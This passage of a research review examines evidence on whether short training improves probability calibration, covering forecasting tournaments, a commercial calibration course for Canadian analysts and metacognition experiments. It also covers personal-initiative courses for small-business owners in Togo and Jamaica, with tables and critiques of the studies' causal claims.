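The improvement is modest in absolute terms. On yes-or-no questions, a perfectly calibrated forecaster who was always 70% sure of the likelier outcome would score 0.42, and one who was always 75% sure would score 0.375. First-year training improved scores by about the difference between these two. The improvement looks larger relative to the variation between forecasters. Trained forecasters' standardised scores were better than those of untrained forecasters by 0.3 to 0.6 of a standard deviation, depending on the year. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average trained forecaster would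 have beaten between 60% and 73% of the untrained ones.

The result also holds under scoring rules other than the Brier score. Mellers and colleagues analysed the first two years, including people who worked in teams, and found the same main effects under the logarithmic rule and one other proper scoring rule.

### Updating and experience

Trained and untrained people made about the same number of forecasts in total, but the trained ones returned to the same question more often:

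| Forecasts per question | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| Year 2 | 1.47 | 1.56 |
| Year 3 | 1.90 | 4.27 |
| Year 4 | 2.53 | 3.11 |

The figure of 4.27 forecasts per question is doubtful. Trained forecasters made 113 forecasts each in year 3, and everyone in the analysis had answered at least 31 questions, so they averaged at most 3.6 forecasts per question.

Updating a forecast improves its score even without improving anyone's judgement, because later forecasts draw on later news. Chang and colleagues estimated how much of the training gain came through more frequent updating. In years 1 and 3, it accounted for about 0.02 on the standardised scale, out of total gains of 0.12 and 0.09. They found no reliable effect of this kind in years 2 and 4, although they claim support for it in three of the four years in their discussion section.

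Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from something else. Mellers and colleagues found that training still predicted better scores after they allowed for how often people updated and when they first forecast. They also scored forecasts from the first week of each question, when people have had little time to update. Among people working alone, those with probability training already led by 0.40 to 0.44 in year 1 and by 0.42 to 0.46 in year 2. But in the second year, the first-week advantage was not statistically reliable across all conditions, and trained teams did slightly worse than untrained ones in that week.

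Forecasting the same question repeatedly, which Chang and colleagues call "targeted practice", is closer to diligence than to practice in the usual sense. A better test of practice is whether people improved after a year in the tournament, and they did not. In year 2, untrained newcomers and untrained veterans both scored 0.39, while trained newcomers scored 0.35 and trained veterans 0.34. In year 3, untrained veterans did worse than untrained newcomers (0.36 against 0.33), but that year's newcomers included people who had already forecast for rival teams. Moore and colleagues also found no difference in calibration between people with one, two and three years of experience.

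This suggests that years of feedback may not be enough to make people well calibrated, despite the record of weather forecasters. The veterans had all chosen to return, which should have favoured them. However, their feedback was slower and more varied than a weather forecaster's. Questions stayed open for more than three months on average, and a lesson from forecasting an election in Taiwan may not help much in forecasting a nuclear test in North Korea.

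### What happened to overconfidence

Moore and colleagues examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people over the first three years. They measured confidence as the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome they thought most likely. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, which makes them overconfident by 2.1 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the figure as 3%. Earlier studies of other tasks had found average overconfidence of about 9 points.

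| | Mean confidence | Share right | Confidence bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | +4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | +2.0 points |
| Team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | +2.8 points |
| Team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | +0.7 points |

Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and trained teams had almost none. About two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from being right more often. Part of that last third may reflect which questions forecasters answered, because they selected their own and the third-year training included advice on choosing them well.

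People declared themselves certain in 7.8% of forecasts and were right in only 84% of those, a lower share than when they said 95%. This drop in accuracy near 100% confidence appeared in all four groups, so the lesson did not teach people when to avoid claiming certainty.

Training kept overconfidence lower for the whole forecasting year, although Moore and colleagues had expected the effect to wear off. Forecasters could reread the lesson and saw their scores regularly, which may have helped. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had also found lower overconfidence months after training, but on quizzes much like those used in the training. The tournament questions were about events that nobody could look up, in subjects the lesson had not covered.

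### Less scatter or better information

People could make fewer extreme forecasts and get a better Brier score just by moving their probabilities away from 0% and 100%. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (*Bias, Information, Noise*, 2021) tried to find out what had changed by dividing forecasting error into three parts. They illustrate the division with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and the forecaster gives the probability of two heads.

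| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | Always 25% | 0.188 |
| Also sees the first toss | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks heads has a 60% chance | Always 36% | 0.200 |
| Sees an unrelated toss and thinks it is the first | 0% after tails, 50% after heads | 0.250 |

The second forecaster has information. The third is biased, because the forecasts are too high on average. The last forecaster's forecasts average 25%, as they should, but they vary for reasons unrelated to the result. This variation is called noise, and in this example it does more harm than the bias.

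For real events, the model uses two quantities that nobody can observe directly. One, $Z^*$, stands for everything that will determine the outcome, and the event happens if $Z^*$ is above zero. The other, $Z$, is the forecaster's reading of the evidence. Both follow a bell curve, and $Z^*$ has a variance of 1. Then

$$\text{bias} = E[Z] - E[Z^*], \qquad \text{information} = \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*), \qquad \text{noise} = \text{Var}(Z) - \text{Cov}(Z, Z^*)$$

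Information is the part of the variation in a forecaster's predictions that moves with the truth, and noise is the rest. Satopää and colleagues estimated these quantities for trained and untrained people who worked alone on 191 yes-or-no questions, using forecasts made 30 days before each outcome became known. To see how much each part contributed to the gain, they replaced the untrained group's values one at a time with the trained group's, in every possible order, and averaged the results.

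| | Untrained | Trained | Reduction in untrained group's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.70 | 6.2% |
| Bias | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.8% |
| Information | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.0% |

Reduced noise accounts for almost nine-tenths of the improvement from training. This is surprising because the project designed the lesson to correct biases, such as ignoring how often things usually happen. Bias in this model means overestimating or underestimating the chance that the status quo will change. The estimates imply that untrained people gave change a 38% chance on average and trained people 37%, although it happened only about 19% of the time. Advice to start from comparison classes therefore had hardly any effect on that error. Satopää and colleagues suggest that it may still have given people a steadier starting point. They also suspect that people became more consistent in turning vague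 impressions such as "very likely" into numbers.

In this model, "noise" includes overconfidence, because random variation pushes some forecasts too close to 0% or 100%. A forecaster can reduce this noise by avoiding extreme numbers. The result is therefore compatible with Moore and colleagues' finding that training reduced overconfidence, and it does not rule out that forecasters simply became more cautious in general.

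The information estimate is slight evidence of a real gain in consistency. If trained people had only pulled every forecast towards the average by the same proportion, enough to lower noise from 0.91 to 0.70, the model's equations imply that the information estimate would have fallen from 0.34 to just over 0.30. It didn't fall, though a drop of that size is at the edge of what the data allow. A gain in consistency would also explain how Mellers and colleagues could find that training improved discrimination when people had learned nothing new about the events, because likely and unlikely events are easier to tell apart when forecasts vary less at random.

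These conclusions depend on the model. Noise is whatever remains after the other two parts, so it could include systematic errors that the equations miss. Satopää and colleagues tested the method on simulated data that broke some of its assumptions and still recovered the true values fairly well.

### How well the causal claim holds up

Because people were assigned at random, the lesson itself probably improved the scores. But Chang and colleagues analysed only people who had attempted more than 30 questions in a year. If the lesson bored less committed volunteers into leaving, the remaining trained group would score better even if nobody had learned anything. The first-year numbers give some reason for concern. Mellers and colleagues report that the project assigned an average of 177 people to each condition, but Chang and colleagues' analysis included 152 untrained people and only 119 and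 113 people in the trained groups.

Results from the second year largely resolve this worry. The project placed slightly more than 200 people in each condition, and the analysis includes 194 untrained and 205 trained people, so hardly anyone can have dropped out of the comparison. Yet the improvement was the largest of the four years. Moore and colleagues also still found less overconfidence after training when they included everyone who had made at least one valid forecast.

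Many people returned and stayed in the same group, so the four years are not independent tests. The newcomers' results are a cleaner test of whether the effect repeats. Among them, training improved scores by 10% in year 2, 3% in year 3 and 7% in year 4. None of these differences was statistically significant by itself, but pooling them gives a standardised gap between trained and untrained newcomers of about 0.07, with a standard error of 0.03, which chance alone would seldom produce.

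Which part of the lesson worked is less clear. The untrained group had no substitute lesson, so trained people could have improved partly because they felt prepared for the task. They did not work harder overall. In the fourth year they reported working 3.7 hours a week, compared with 4.1 for the untrained group, a difference that was not statistically significant. In year 1, scenario and probability training taught rather different things but helped people working alone equally, so something they had in common, such as the warning about biases, may have mattered more than comparison classes or any other single technique. However, in the larger sample that included teams, Mellers and colleagues found probability training somewhat more effective, so the techniques probably made some difference.

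The project never tested the ten pieces of CHAMPS KNOW separately. Chang and colleagues looked in forecasters' written explanations for clues about which principles helped, but the forecasters had chosen for themselves which ones to apply. Adding the political advice did not visibly increase the gain. Improvements were smaller in years 3 and 4 than in earlier years, though the questions and many of the forecasters had also changed.

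The volunteers were also above average in intelligence and political knowledge, according to *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a later paper from the project by Mellers and others. Within this group, Chang and colleagues found no sign after the first year that training helped people with higher test scores more or less than others. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is little evidence about people without a degree or without any interest in foreign affairs, whom the project hardly sampled. Employees required to attend a course may also respond differently from people who signed up to forecast in their spare time.

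IARPA later ran another tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. In its first trial, in 2018, hundreds of volunteers and paid online workers answered more than 150 questions alongside automated models, according to Beger (2019). The competition aimed to combine human and machine forecasts rather than to test whether an hour of training helps. A more direct replication would give the control group an equally long lesson on something else, such as the history of the countries in the questions, and compare first forecasts as well as daily averages. Any advantage the trained group still had could not come from simply taking a course or from updating more often.

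## A commercial calibration course for intelligence analysts

Hubbard Decision Research, a consulting firm, sells an online course in calibration that takes three to four hours. Kelly and Mandel tested it on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Afterwards, the analysts were much less overconfident when they gave ranges, but more underconfident when they answered true-or-false questions. The course seems to have taught them to express less confidence, whether or not they had been overconfident.

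The study was independent of the seller. Kelly and Mandel worked at Canada's defence research agency, and an intelligence organisation that already used the course had asked for an evaluation. The government paid the usual price for the licences, and the seller's only role was to check the description of the course for accuracy.

### What the course teaches

The course has six video modules and six tests, with 100 true-or-false statements and 100 range questions. The questions cover general knowledge, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth or whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus. Trainees rate their confidence in each true-or-false answer from 50 to 100%, and for each range question they give a range they are 90% sure contains the true figure. After each test they see the correct answers and how their score compares with the score expected at their level of confidence.

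They also learn a four-step procedure. A trainee asked for a range for the population of Toronto in 2020, for example, first picks one that is far too wide, say 1 million to 20 million. The course recommends this because most people start with a narrow range and then don't widen it enough.

Next, she tests her range with an equivalent bet. A 90% range leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, so she should be 95% sure that the true figure is below her upper limit and 95% sure that it is above her lower one. She imagines two games with a $1,000 prize. She wins Game A if Toronto has fewer than 20 million people, her upper limit. Game B is a wheel spin that wins 95% of the time. She would rather play Game A, which means that she is more than 95% sure and can lower the limit. At 8 million she prefers the wheel, so she has gone too far. At 9 million she has no preference, and she stops there. She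 sets the lower limit the same way, at 2.5 million.

On a true-or-false question, the trainee adjusts her confidence instead. If she has said 80%, she compares a bet on her answer with a wheel that wins 80% of the time, and lowers her confidence if she prefers the wheel. This helps people put a number on how sure they feel, but it doesn't test whether they should feel that sure. A trainee who is sure of a wrong figure for Toronto will still choose to bet on it.

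The third step is the premortem, which the course takes from Gary Klein, who described it as a way to find flaws in a project. The trainee assumes that her range is wrong and explains how that could have happened. She may be remembering a figure for Toronto that leaves out the suburbs, so she widens the range to between 2 million and 11 million. Koriat and colleagues had used a similar exercise, asking people for reasons against their chosen answers.

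Finally, she corrects for her record. If only 6 of her last 10 ranges contained the true figure, she widens this one again. Koriat and colleagues thought people trained in the 1980 experiments had simply adjusted their numbers in much the same way.

The equivalent bet can raise or lower a trainee's confidence, but the premortem is likely to lower it. Kelly and Mandel found that the rest of the course is also geared more toward lowering confidence than raising it. Trainees are told several times that most people are overconfident at first, and the course's tables list two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence.

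### Opposite results on two kinds of question

The analysts had worked in intelligence for five years on average, and 60% had a postgraduate degree. About a week before the course, they answered 20 true-or-false questions on which of two cities had more people, and gave 90% confidence ranges for the populations of 20 cities. They took a second test with new questions, typically a day or two after finishing the course. Kelly and Mandel had matched the two tests using results from an earlier group of people, who got 69% of the true-or-false questions right in each set.

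The table shows the average results. Kelly and Mandel report the share of true-or-false answers that were right, but show the separate averages for bias only in a graph, so the table's other figures are estimates based on their overall averages and test statistics.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the true figure (target 90%) | about 38% | about 74% |
| Confidence bias on ranges | about +0.52 | about +0.16 |
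| True-or-false answers that were right | 80% | 76% |
| Mean confidence in true-or-false answers | about 70% | about 62% |
| Confidence bias on true-or-false answers | about −0.10 | about −0.14 |

Before the course, about 8 ranges in 20 contained the true figure; afterwards about 15 did. A well-calibrated analyst would have managed 18. On the true-or-false questions, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so. This change was much smaller than the improvement on ranges, but it was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). Miscalibration, which counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, also rose slightly on these questions, but the increase was not statistically significant.

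Either test alone would have been misleading, because the course would have looked like a great success on the ranges and harmful on the true-or-false questions. Averaging the two would have been even more misleading, because the combined bias fell from 0.21 to 0.01, which suggests an almost perfect cure. The final figure is close to zero because overconfident ranges offset underconfident true-or-false answers. Kelly and Mandel had expected overconfidence on both tasks and called it "fortuitous" that the biases went in opposite directions.

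Even the better result on ranges is weak evidence of what the analysts learned, because anyone can include the true figure more often by following the course's advice to start with very wide ranges. One analyst consistently gave figures well above 10 billion, more than the world's population, but leaving this person out did not change the findings.

Kelly and Mandel had no untrained comparison group, so the change could have come from taking the test twice. But practice is unlikely to make people more underconfident. In another experiment, *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), average underconfidence fell from 14.5 to 6.3 points between the start and end of a task, and it fell significantly even in the group that received no feedback. The task was different, so the comparison is only a rough guide. Kelly and Mandel's lack of a later test is a more serious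 gap, because an employer can't tell from results over a few days whether the effect lasts.

### Why the gains did not go together

Analysts who improved most on ranges did not tend to improve more on true-or-false questions, as would be expected if the course had made them better at judging their own knowledge. The correlation between the two improvements was −0.06 for miscalibration and −0.10 for bias, neither reliably different from zero. Both tasks were about city populations, so a difference in subject can't explain this.

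Kelly and Mandel took the missing correlation as further evidence that the course had only lowered confidence, but it fits that explanation no better than the alternative. If some analysts had become much more cautious in general and others only a little, the first group should have lowered their confidence more on both tasks, and the changes in bias would have been correlated. Perhaps the analysts learned two separate habits, widening their ranges and stating lower percentages. Twenty questions of each type may also have been too few to measure one person's improvement. The two averages moved in opposite directions, which is much better evidence than the correlations.

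The reason the analysts were underconfident on the true-or-false questions matters because many of their real forecasts have a similar form. Mandel and his colleague Alan Barnes had earlier found underconfidence in more than 2,000 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. Analysts may hedge because they expect more blame for a confident mistake than for a vague answer. If this habit of hedging carried over to the test, the course could make their daily forecasts less informative.

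But the hard–easy effect is a simpler explanation. The analysts got 80% of the questions right before the course, compared with 69% in the earlier group, and most people are underconfident on questions that easy. Comparing them with people in other jobs who also get 80% right would show whether intelligence analysts are unusually underconfident.

### Can people learn to spot their own mistakes?

Researchers have used perception experiments to test whether training can do more than lower confidence. In these experiments, people make hundreds of quick judgements about images and rate their confidence in each. The researchers can adjust the difficulty so that everyone gets about three-quarters right, which keeps changes in skill from affecting the results.

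They also use a measure that separates how confident people are from how well their confidence tracks their mistakes. Suppose the task is to say whether a grid contains more Xs or more Os. The hit rate is how often someone says "X" when there are more Xs, and the false-alarm rate is how often they say "X" when there are more Os. Then

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}), \qquad \text{metacognitive efficiency} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

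where $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A person with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has a $d'$ of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. Meta-$d'$ is the $d'$ we would infer from the confidence ratings if the person had used all the evidence behind the answers when giving them. If it is 1.26, the efficiency is 0.75. The person's confidence separates right from wrong answers only as well as one would expect from someone who gets 74% right and judges confidence perfectly.

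*Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues, 2019) reported that training improves this efficiency. People judged which of two images was brighter and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Over eight sessions of 270 judgements, 29 people earned points for confidence ratings that matched their accuracy, while a control group of 32 earned points for coping with harder images. Both groups took tests without points or feedback before and after training.

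Efficiency rose in the group that received feedback on confidence but not in the control group. The feedback group's calibration scores also improved on a memory task it hadn't trained on, though the evidence that efficiency itself transferred to that task was inconclusive. The group's average confidence went up, which shows that calibration training doesn't always make people more cautious.

Rouy, de Gardelle and colleagues (2022), in *Metacognitive Improvement*, reanalysed the original data and found that the gain in efficiency had appeared by the first training session. Between the first and last training sessions, the group given feedback on confidence improved no more than the control group. Average confidence also jumped within the first five judgements of the first session, before people had seen any scores from it, so something other than long practice must have caused the jump.

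The points system is one possible cause. On the first test, a rating of 1 meant "very low confidence", which a person would naturally use for a guess. During training, the scoring treated the four ratings as a 0, 33, 67 or 100% chance of being right, but even a guess between two images has a 50% chance. Someone who was 60% sure would expect 0.40 points for a rating of 1, 0.69 for a 2, 0.76 for a 3 and 0.60 for a 4. Anyone who understood the rules would therefore stop using the two lowest ratings. Using two ratings consistently may be easier than using four, which could raise measured efficiency without any gain in self-knowledge.

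Carpenter and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated what would happen if people merely raised their ratings, and found that efficiency would fall instead of rising. But their simulation shifted existing ratings upwards, so it doesn't rule out that people became more consistent because they used fewer ratings.

The first test had also offered no reward for good confidence ratings. Rouy and colleagues repeated the experiment with rewards in every session and a scale from 50 to 100%. They registered the plan in advance, tested 18 people and compared them with the original control group. Efficiency did not improve between the first and last sessions. The data were about six times as likely if training had no effect as if it had one.

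This is only moderate evidence against the training. The sample was small, and participants' efficiency was already fairly high in the first session, which may have left little room for improvement. They had also received instructions and practice with feedback before the first confidence rating in that session. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's subjects learned almost everything from their first round of feedback. If these participants likewise learned what they needed from the instructions and practice, comparing the first and last sessions would not detect that improvement.

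A much larger study also found no improvement in self-monitoring. Haddara and Rahnev (2022), in *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition*, had 443 people judge 330 grids of Xs and Os. A random half were told after every judgement whether they had been right. Metacognitive efficiency was 0.73 with feedback and 0.75 without it. In a second experiment, 75 people did 3,500 trials over seven days, and feedback again showed no benefit among the 60 people included in the analysis. Baranski and Petrusic had reported better discrimination after this kind of feedback, but the new experiments deserve more weight because they were larger.

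Feedback did help people choose a suitable overall level of confidence. Without feedback, people who were better at the task were no more confident than the others (a correlation of 0.006). With feedback, the correlation was 0.27. People who often saw the word "wrong" could work out that they were doing badly, even though they were no better at telling which of their next answers would be wrong. This benefit did not transfer to a nearly identical task. When everyone moved on to judging red and blue circles without feedback, the correlation in the trained group dropped to 0.002.

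These experiments make it doubtful that feedback alone improves self-monitoring, but they don't establish whether that is true for analysts. A person who sees a grid for half a second has few clues about whether their answer is right, whereas an analyst can notice that she has read a lot about Turkey and almost nothing about Chad. A course that taught people to look for such differences in their knowledge might do better than one that mainly reports their scores.

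### The case for short courses

Hubbard Decision Research reports much more favourable results for its training. In a 2016 book, its founder, Douglas Hubbard, and his co-author, Richard Seiersen, write that the firm has trained well over 1,000 people since 2001. They report that 80% of trainees are ideally calibrated after the fifth test, 10% improve but don't reach ideal calibration, and 10% don't improve significantly.

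These are the seller's own numbers, and they come from quizzes within the training, where people answer the kind of question they have just practised. The tests are also short, so Hubbard has to allow for luck when deciding who counts as calibrated. The online course, for example, tells trainees that they are probably overconfident if fewer than 14 of their 20 ranges contain the true figure. Someone whose ranges contain it only three-quarters of the time would still reach 14 on nearly four tests out of five. Kelly and Mandel's analysts took the same sort of tests during their course, but when the questions changed to city populations, their ranges still contained the true figure only about three-quarters of the time.

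Hubbard's best evidence from outside the classroom is from 1997, when he trained 16 analysts at Giga Information Group, a firm that researched the computer industry. He then gave them 20 predictions to judge, such as whether Intel would release a certain processor by June. Sixteen of the firm's clients, all chief information officers, judged the same predictions without training. According to Hubbard, the analysts were close to perfectly calibrated and the clients were very overconfident. This is a better test than a quiz because nobody could look up the answers. But the analysts, unlike the clients, studied the industry for a living, so they might have done better than the clients even without the course. Hubbard also did not assign people to training at random, and 20 predictions about one industry over five months are a small sample.

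*Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023) offers more recent support. In the study, 153 business students made 52 forecasts of American college football games over 11 weeks. The more challenging version of the training took less than 30 minutes, modestly reduced overconfidence, and improved calibration and Brier scores. The training was generic, so the gain carried over to a different subject, and students needed no expert to guide them. The result is interesting if it holds up, because Martin and Mandel's larger experiments had found no benefit from feedback without a facilitator.

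Gruetzemacher and colleagues call it a "proof of concept". They used coarsened exact matching, which compares students with similar recorded characteristics. This method can't correct for unrecorded differences, which might include how closely a student follows football. The students may also have simply moved their forecasts closer to 50%.

A half-hour course that mainly teaches people to lower their confidence can still be useful. An overconfident sales team that learns to state lower probabilities will plan its stock better, even if it gets no better at telling good leads from bad ones. The same course could harm a team that already hedges too much. Kelly and Mandel therefore advise employers to consider which kind of error matters more to them and check whether a course mainly lowers people's confidence.

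## Training small-business owners in initiative in Togo and Jamaica

Small-business owners in Togo who were offered a month-long course in initiative had profits about 30% higher over the next two years than owners who were offered nothing. Owners offered a standard business course of the same length had profits 11% higher, a difference that could have been chance. In Jamaica, a similar initiative course improved sales and profits for only a few months, and only among men. Both trials assigned owners at random, so they are good evidence of how the courses affected business results, but it is harder to tell whether the owners became more enterprising and whether that is why their profits rose.

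The psychologist Michael Frese developed the training with colleagues at Leuphana University of Lüneburg in Germany. He defines personal initiative as behaviour that is self-starting, future-oriented and persistent. A self-starting shopkeeper tries something that the other shops on the street don't do. A future-oriented one considers what could help or threaten the business in a year, and a persistent one has a second and third plan ready when the first fails. Frese and his colleagues regard initiative as a mindset, which is more stable than a mood but easier to change than a personality trait. Their definition doesn't require the actions to be useful, so the trials used profits to test whether they were.

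### What the owners practised

*Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2017) describes the Togo course. Classes of about 20 met for three half-days a week over four weeks, a total of 36 hours. Some owners couldn't read, so the trainers relied on pictures, group work and local languages.

In one exercise, the trainer gives the class a short rule, such as "Act first – be ahead of your competitors". The owners then study an example business owner's schedule for a working day and mark where he started something himself and where he only reacted to events. For each reaction, they suggest what he could have done instead.

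Next, the owners do the same with their own last working day. An owner who spent the quiet hours waiting for customers might decide to plan advertising during those hours instead. Each owner presents the new schedule, and the trainer and the other owners use the rule to critique it.

Most of the practice outside the classroom came after the course. Each owner planned a project, ideally a new product, service or way of working, and signed a contract with themselves to apply what they had learned. A trainer then visited the business for three hours a month over four months to help carry out the project. Only owners who had attended at least 10 of the 12 classes received these visits.

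The standard course, Business Edge, came from the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group. It had the same number of classes and visits as the initiative course but taught accounting, marketing, staff management and business registration. On finance, for example, it explained how to keep records and what a bank requires for a loan. The initiative course left owners to find lenders themselves and encouraged them to look for unusual sources of money.

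### Two years of results in Togo

The trial involved 1,500 owners in Lomé, the capital. Their businesses were small and unregistered, with average profits of $199 a month and a median of $84. The researchers put the owners in groups of three, matched by sex, broad sector and similar profits. They randomly assigned one owner from each group to the initiative course, one to the standard course and one to no training. About 84% of those invited to each course attended, but the results cover everyone invited, so a course can't look better than it was because people dropped out.

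The table shows how much higher each group's monthly profits were than the untrained group's.

| Time since the course | Initiative course | Standard course |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | +25% | +7% |
| 9–10 months | +28% | +21% |
| 16–17 months | +13% | −5% |
| 28–29 months | +56% | +17% |
| All four surveys | +30% | +11% |

The overall gain from the initiative course was $60 a month. Allowing for chance, the data are compatible with a gain of 15 to 44%. For the standard course, they are compatible with anything from a 3% loss to a 25% gain, so the trial doesn't show that ordinary business training is useless. The research review *Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) finds that such training has modest positive effects on average. Still, if the two courses in Togo were equally effective, a difference as large as the one observed would rarely occur by chance (p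 = 0.014).

The initiative course cost $756 per person invited and the standard course $718. With gains of $60 a month, the initiative course paid for itself in about a year. Campos and colleagues estimate that the return would have been 82% of the cost even if the gains had stopped after two years.

Frese both developed the course and co-wrote the study, but the team registered its analysis plan in advance. Slightly more trained than untrained owners answered the surveys, which could have inflated the measured gain. If the extra missing owners in the untrained group had earned as much as an owner at the 95th percentile of the initiative group, the gain would shrink to about 20%. It would disappear only if those missing owners had been the most successful of all, which is unlikely.

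The researchers measured initiative itself in several ways. Owners rated seven statements, such as "I actively attack problems", from 1 to 5. They also described the changes they had made to their businesses in the past six months. Two local coders gave one point for each minor change, such as painting a wall, and two for each major one, such as moving the business. The coders then rated each owner's main change from 0 to 5 for initiative. A furniture maker scored highly for finding European designs online, tracking down an unusual imitation leather and building several prototypes.

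| | Untrained | Standard course | Initiative course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, first survey | 4.23 | 4.33 | 4.39 |
| Questionnaire, last survey | 4.47 | 4.51 | 4.58 |
| Points for changes made | 1.08 | 1.58 | 1.78 |
| Rating of main change | 1.54 | 1.94 | 2.16 |

The initiative group did best on every measure. It still had higher questionnaire scores than the untrained group in the last survey, when the standard course no longer had a clear effect. But the untrained group's average rose by 0.25 between the first and last surveys, more than the course ever added, so a before-and-after comparison would have been very misleading.

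Both courses led owners to adopt about the same number of recommended business practices, even though the initiative course didn't concentrate on teaching them. Practices alone therefore can't explain why the initiative course's graduates earned more. Those graduates also introduced more new products, made more large investments and had better access to finance. Campos and colleagues calculate that practices, initiative, investment, new lines of business and finance together account for the whole gain. But the calculation can't establish that these changes caused the gain, because the researchers assigned only the courses at random. An owner whose profits rose for some other reason would also have found it easier to invest and borrow.

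### Men and women after seven years

In 2021 the researchers interviewed 1,250 of the 1,500 owners again. Campos, Frese and colleagues (2025) report in *Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success* that the initiative group was earning $91 (52%) a month more than the untrained group. Owners who took the standard course gained $28 a month, which was still not statistically significant. If the gains from initiative training also held between surveys, each owner who received it earned over $6,900 extra in seven and a half years.

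Men and women benefited equally at first, but their results later diverged. The table shows the effect of the initiative course, in 2021 dollars.

| Gain over the untrained group | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit, first two years | $65 | $61 |
| Monthly profit, after seven years | $148 | $39 |
| Range allowing for chance, after seven years | $60 to $236 | −$27 to $105 |
| Business capital, after seven years | $3,627 | $1,166 |
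| Initiative questionnaire, first two years | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Initiative questionnaire, after seven years | 0.11 | 0.09 |

The women's profit gain at seven years was not statistically significant, but it may not have been zero. The difference between the men's and women's gains was borderline significant (p = 0.053), as was the growth in the men's gain over time (p = 0.074). The drop in the women's gain could easily be due to chance.

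Campos and colleagues think the men benefited from a cycle in which success made them more confident, and confidence led them to invest and grow their businesses further. Trained men had built up 81% more capital than untrained men, largely in machinery, equipment and vehicles. They also had higher self-efficacy, meaning confidence in their ability to, for example, set prices or manage staff. Trained women showed no gain in self-efficacy, and their gain in capital was not statistically significant.

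Capital could account for much of the men's $148 gain. The extra $3,627 in capital would have to earn about 4% a month to explain all of it. Earlier research that Campos and colleagues cite put the return at 2 to 3% a month for small firms that already have some capital, which would explain $73 to $109. The course gave nobody any money, so the men probably got the extra capital by reinvesting earlier profits.

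The evidence for self-efficacy is weaker. After two years, trained men were already earning more but were no more confident than untrained men, so confidence can't explain the early gain. Their confidence may have grown later because their businesses did well. The researchers measured the later rise in confidence at the same time as the later rise in capital, so they can't tell whether confidence led to investment. They also say they can't separate the effect of capital from that of better skills and attitudes.

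The researchers also couldn't establish why women gained less. About 71% of the women worked in commerce, typically selling food or clothing, compared with 22% of the men. A food stall may not benefit much from more equipment, but men and women did such different work that the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the trade from the effect of the owner's sex. They found no sign that women had moved their gains into other family businesses. Women may have spent the money on their households, but the researchers didn't ask about household spending in the long-term survey.

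### A short-lived gain in Jamaica

In *The Impact of Soft-Skills Training for Entrepreneurs in Jamaica* (2020), Ubfal, Arraiz and colleagues randomly assigned 945 owners in and around Kingston to one of two courses or to no training. Both courses had ten weekly four-hour classes, and the first five taught personal initiative. The intensive course spent the other five on perseverance, such as learning from mistakes and dealing with setbacks, while the combined course spent them on business skills such as record-keeping and costing. Each course cost about $212 per person and included no visits to the owners' businesses.

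Three months later, owners from the intensive course scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the untrained group on a combined measure of sales and profits. All of this gain came from men. By twelve months the gain had disappeared, and the estimate was slightly negative. The combined course never had a statistically significant effect on sales and profits.

Ubfal and colleagues suggest that the combined course tried to teach too many ideas at once. Its students learned the business material, and 79% answered one test question about it correctly, compared with 60% of those in the intensive course. But the difference between the two courses' effects on sales and profits could easily be due to chance, so the trial doesn't show that adding business lessons makes an initiative course less effective.

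Even the early gain is uncertain because 27% of owners didn't answer the first survey and 41% didn't answer the second. Telephone scams had made many Jamaicans wary of strangers asking about money. When the researchers adjusted for the kinds of owners who tended not to respond, the gain at three months fell to 0.21 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant.

At twelve months, the researchers also tested perseverance with a game. Owners counted the triangles in a figure and could win about $4 for an easy figure or $15 for a hard one. Everyone first tried one of each, and only one person solved the hard figure. The owners then chose which kind to attempt in each of four more rounds. About 38% of those from the intensive course chose the hard figure every time, compared with 30% of the untrained group.

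That difference was not statistically significant, but a summary measure of all the choices in the game rose by 0.21 standard deviations, which was significant only at the weaker 10% level. The individual results were not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. It is also unclear how useful this kind of perseverance is. Since 92% of people solved the first easy figure, choosing a hard one made financial sense only for someone with at least a 23% chance of solving it. Someone who has just failed badly and keeps choosing hard figures may be persistent, overconfident or both.

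A second game offered owners more money for doing a task alone than for accepting help. The researchers intended it as a test of initiative, and neither course had any effect on owners' choices. However, those choices were also unrelated to owners' questionnaire scores for initiative, so the game may not have measured it. Refusing help is also a strange test of initiative, because asking for help often shows initiative.

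### Why the two countries might differ

The most obvious difference is that trainers visited owners in Togo for four months to help them apply the course, while owners in Jamaica had no help after the last class. The businesses also differed in age. About a third of the Jamaican firms were no more than a year old, while half the men in Togo had run theirs for at least 8 years and half the women for at least 11. Togo was also poorer, and the Togolese women had less schooling. Owners there may have had more to gain from the course, but an earlier analysis of the Togo data found no sign that less-educated women benefited more.

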